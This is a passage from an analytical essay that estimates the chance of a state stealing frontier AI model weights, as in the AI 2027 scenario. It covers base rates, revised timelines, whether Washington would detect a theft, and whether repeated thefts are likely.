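| Event and basis | By end of February 2027 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State theft: none on record, all thefts known | 3% | 12% | 26% |
| State theft: none on record, half of thefts hidden | 6% | 20% | 38% |
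| State theft: none on record, danger doubles every year | 8% | 32% | 67% |
| State theft: a sceptic who started at 5% a year | 1% | 5% | 12% |
| State theft: median respondent in the 2024 workshop poll | at least 3% | at least 14% | at least 34% |
| Leak: two on record since March 2023 | 14% | 47% | 78% |
| Leak: the same, without the leak that starts the clock | 9% | 31% | 59% |
| Leak or theft by anyone: Metaculus forecasts | 4–6% | 17–24% | 41–55% |

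The highest estimate for February, 14 per cent, is for leaks, which can happen without spies or a government. The estimates for state theft run from 1 to 8 per cent. The Metaculus forecasts of about 5 per cent include leaks and thefts by criminals, so the chance of state theft alone must be lower.

A state theft by the end of February would have a 50% chance only if the risk over these 86 days averaged about 48 times its average since March 2023, assuming every past theft is publicly known. If half of past thefts are hidden, 24 times would be enough. A sudden order from Beijing could raise the risk that much, but the record contains no sign that one is coming.

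Low figures for February are a weak objection to the story, though, because any short period gets a low figure. Someone certain of a state theft by the end of 2029, but with no idea when, would put the chance of one by the end of February at only about 8 per cent. The last column is a better test of whether a theft is likely at all. The estimates there of a sceptic and of someone who expects the danger to double every year differ by 55 percentage points, and a February without a theft would do very little to settle their disagreement.

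### If the date depends on the model

In AI 2027, China steals the weights in February 2027 because Agent-2 exists by then and Chinese leaders recognise how useful it is. If real AI progress is slower or faster than in the story, the theft should come later or earlier.

In August 2026, the evidence still pointed to a delay. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimated that progress was running at about 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace. The story places the theft in February 2027, 22 months after it was published. At 90 per cent of the story's pace, the same progress would take a little over 24 months, moving the theft to April 2027. At 70 per cent, it would take a little over 31 months, moving the theft to November 2027.

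Three months later, the group reversed its view. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up was due to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which the story doesn't reach until five months later. If everything in the story happened five months early, China would steal the weights in about September 2026.

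No such theft is publicly known, but Ding's copying at Google and the break-in at OpenAI stayed hidden for so long that this is almost no evidence about the last three months. The five-month lead is also uncertain. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The November forecast was published in a hurry, with a warning that its modelling might contain errors, although the forecasters thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a pace less than a 4 per cent chance by November.

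The AI 2027 forecasters now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They mean a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Their story dates it to August 2027. An outside blogger, thezvi, disputes this forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of such a system in 2027 at under 50 per cent, though "not so far under". He adds that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a lot.

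The slow and fast readings of AI 2027 put the theft anywhere between September 2026 and November 2027. For the part of that range still to come, the end-of-2027 column is a fairer comparison than the February one, and most of its estimates for state theft are between 12 and 32 per cent. The 32 per cent estimate is closest to the logic of AI 2027 because it allows for the risk to rise as models improve.

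In AI 2027, China holds back for years and then makes one decisive attempt, so the danger doesn't quite rise smoothly either. Someone who believes this story should largely ignore the lack of known state thefts so far and directly estimate the chance that China gives the order in 2027 and the chance that the operation then works. The chance of a theft is 25 per cent if both are 50 per cent, and 56 per cent if both are 75 per cent. These inputs are only illustrations, and we can't tell from the number of past incidents which pair is closer to the truth.

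The group's most recent comment is more cautious than its story. Lifland, Dean and others expect that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably copy the methods behind it "and maybe even the model weights". The chance that China will steal the weights is lower than the chance that it could, since it would also have to decide to try.

### Whether Washington would notice

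The tighter defences in AI 2027 depend on the US government finding out about the theft. Dean based this part of the story on a poll from an online session about AI security forecasting on 23 January 2025. Participants estimated a 46.9 per cent chance that, if a state stole American frontier weights in 2027, the US government would find out in under a month.

Dean adjusted this figure "up slightly", because the government in the story already pays close attention to AI, and concluded that it would find out within four weeks. The reason is sensible, but the adjustment turns an event that the respondents thought slightly less likely than not into the expected outcome. The decimal means little, because there were only ten participants, and there may have been only nine answers, since the poll's citation gives a response rate of 90 per cent. If the figure is a mean, which Dean doesn't specify,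 one person in ten moving from 20 to 80 per cent would have raised it above 50.

The same participants gave a 32.8 per cent chance that, if the government learned that China had stolen a model able to solve every task in a well-known set of hacking challenges, it would step in urgently to raise security to SL5 within six months. Multiplying this by the chance that the government notices the theft within a month gives about a 15 per cent chance that it does both. Dean assumes a slower response, allowing about 12 months to get from WSL3 to WSL5, which is easier to believe.

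Dean also raises the poll's estimate of a 41.5 per cent chance that Stargate, OpenAI's giant data-centre project, or a cluster of similar size would meet SL5 standards before 2028. He has the leading American developer reach WSL5 around the end of 2027, again because events in the story move faster than his respondents assumed. Both upward adjustments favour the defenders, so they make repeated thefts less likely in the story than the poll alone would suggest.

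If the respondents were right about detection, a 2027 theft would have a 53 per cent chance of going unnoticed in Washington for at least a month. During that time, OpenBrain would have no new reason to strengthen its defences, and the intruders could stay in its network and copy the next version of the model. With no need to hurry, they would have much less reason to take everything in one conspicuous operation.

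Even if Washington did notice, a president who was planning covert retaliation might prefer to keep the theft secret.

### One theft, several or none

In AI 2027, China steals no more weights after February 2027, although OpenBrain builds two much stronger models, Agent-3 and Agent-4, later that year. Critics have called this naive. They would expect China to try again, because it has spies in the company, knows how the company's systems work and has already succeeded once. They add that China could copy much of a newer model's ability by training on its answers.

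The method used earlier to estimate yearly rates partly supports the critics. If no state theft were on record by the end of February 2027, the chance of one in the remaining ten months of the year would be 9 per cent. If one were on record, the chance of another in the same period would be 25 per cent, because a success is evidence that such operations work. That assumes the defences stay the same. If they improved enough to cut the danger to a tenth, the chance would drop to 3 per cent.

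The main answer to the critics in the scenario is the size of Agent-3's file, about ten terabytes. After the first theft, OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres. This does little harm to its research, but a similar theft would now take more than three months, which means that no more than about 1.3 megabytes per second could leave unnoticed. OpenBrain can accept this limit more easily than most companies because it keeps Agent-3 in-house and doesn't have to send answers to millions of customers.

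The limit alone wouldn't stop an OC5 operation, so the story also relies on inspections of the data centres and on American spies, who are confident they would learn in advance if China was preparing such an operation. That is a lot to expect of them, since they failed to prevent the theft of Agent-2.

Dean's figures also imply that OpenBrain would remain vulnerable for about three months after the theft. They put its security at 3.8 in April 2027 and 4.3 in August. If it improves steadily between those dates, it reaches WSL4 at about the end of May. Below that level, its security would not stop a standard state operation from stealing its next model.

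Upload limits also work less well on smaller files, and in Dean's projections the best model shrinks from ten terabytes in April 2027 to five in December. The thieves could shrink it further by quantising it before sending it, as someone had done with miqu, the leaked Mistral model. Going from 8 bits per weight to 4 would leave 2.5 terabytes, which would take just over three weeks to upload at 1.3 megabytes per second. The copy would be somewhat worse but, like miqu, still useful.

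One of the story's authors conceded much of this when readers raised it. He found it very plausible that China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4, and called the choice to include only one theft a toss-up. He reasoned that OpenBrain and the government could easily make a second theft harder and, above all, slower to prepare. China was also only two or three months behind after the first theft, so the gain from another no longer seemed worth the greater effort.

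The second of these reasons is stronger than it looks because the story moves so fast. Only three models worth stealing exist before OpenBrain reaches WSL5 in December 2027, so an operation that takes months to prepare can't happen many times. But a two-month lead also matters far more when AI research runs at many times its normal speed. In August 2027, some Chinese officials in AI 2027 want to try again, perhaps by getting people into a data centre.

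A researcher who commented on a draft came to think a second theft was more likely than not, though he still thought there might be only one. He had become less confident in upload limits because developers were moving towards smaller models that got more of their ability from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A thief might transfer what a model learned at that stage to a different model without having the whole file.

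Another possibility is that China never steals the weights. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper with two contrasting futures, describes one in which Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China gets there through distillation, smuggled chips and rented computing power in other countries, and weight theft plays no part. Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls on chips and distillation, so it had reason to write about those. Even so, the paper describes a China that is almost as close to the frontier as the one in AI 2027, without attempting the theft that China could carry out "perhaps only once" in that scenario.

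The critics' strongest argument assumes that the first theft has already succeeded. If it has, two thefts in 2027 seem at least as likely as exactly one, because there is a fair chance that nobody in Washington notices the first for a month, and the defences don't reach WSL4 until about the end of May. Without that assumption, the estimates in the table give a 68 per cent chance of no state theft in 2027, even if the danger doubles every year.
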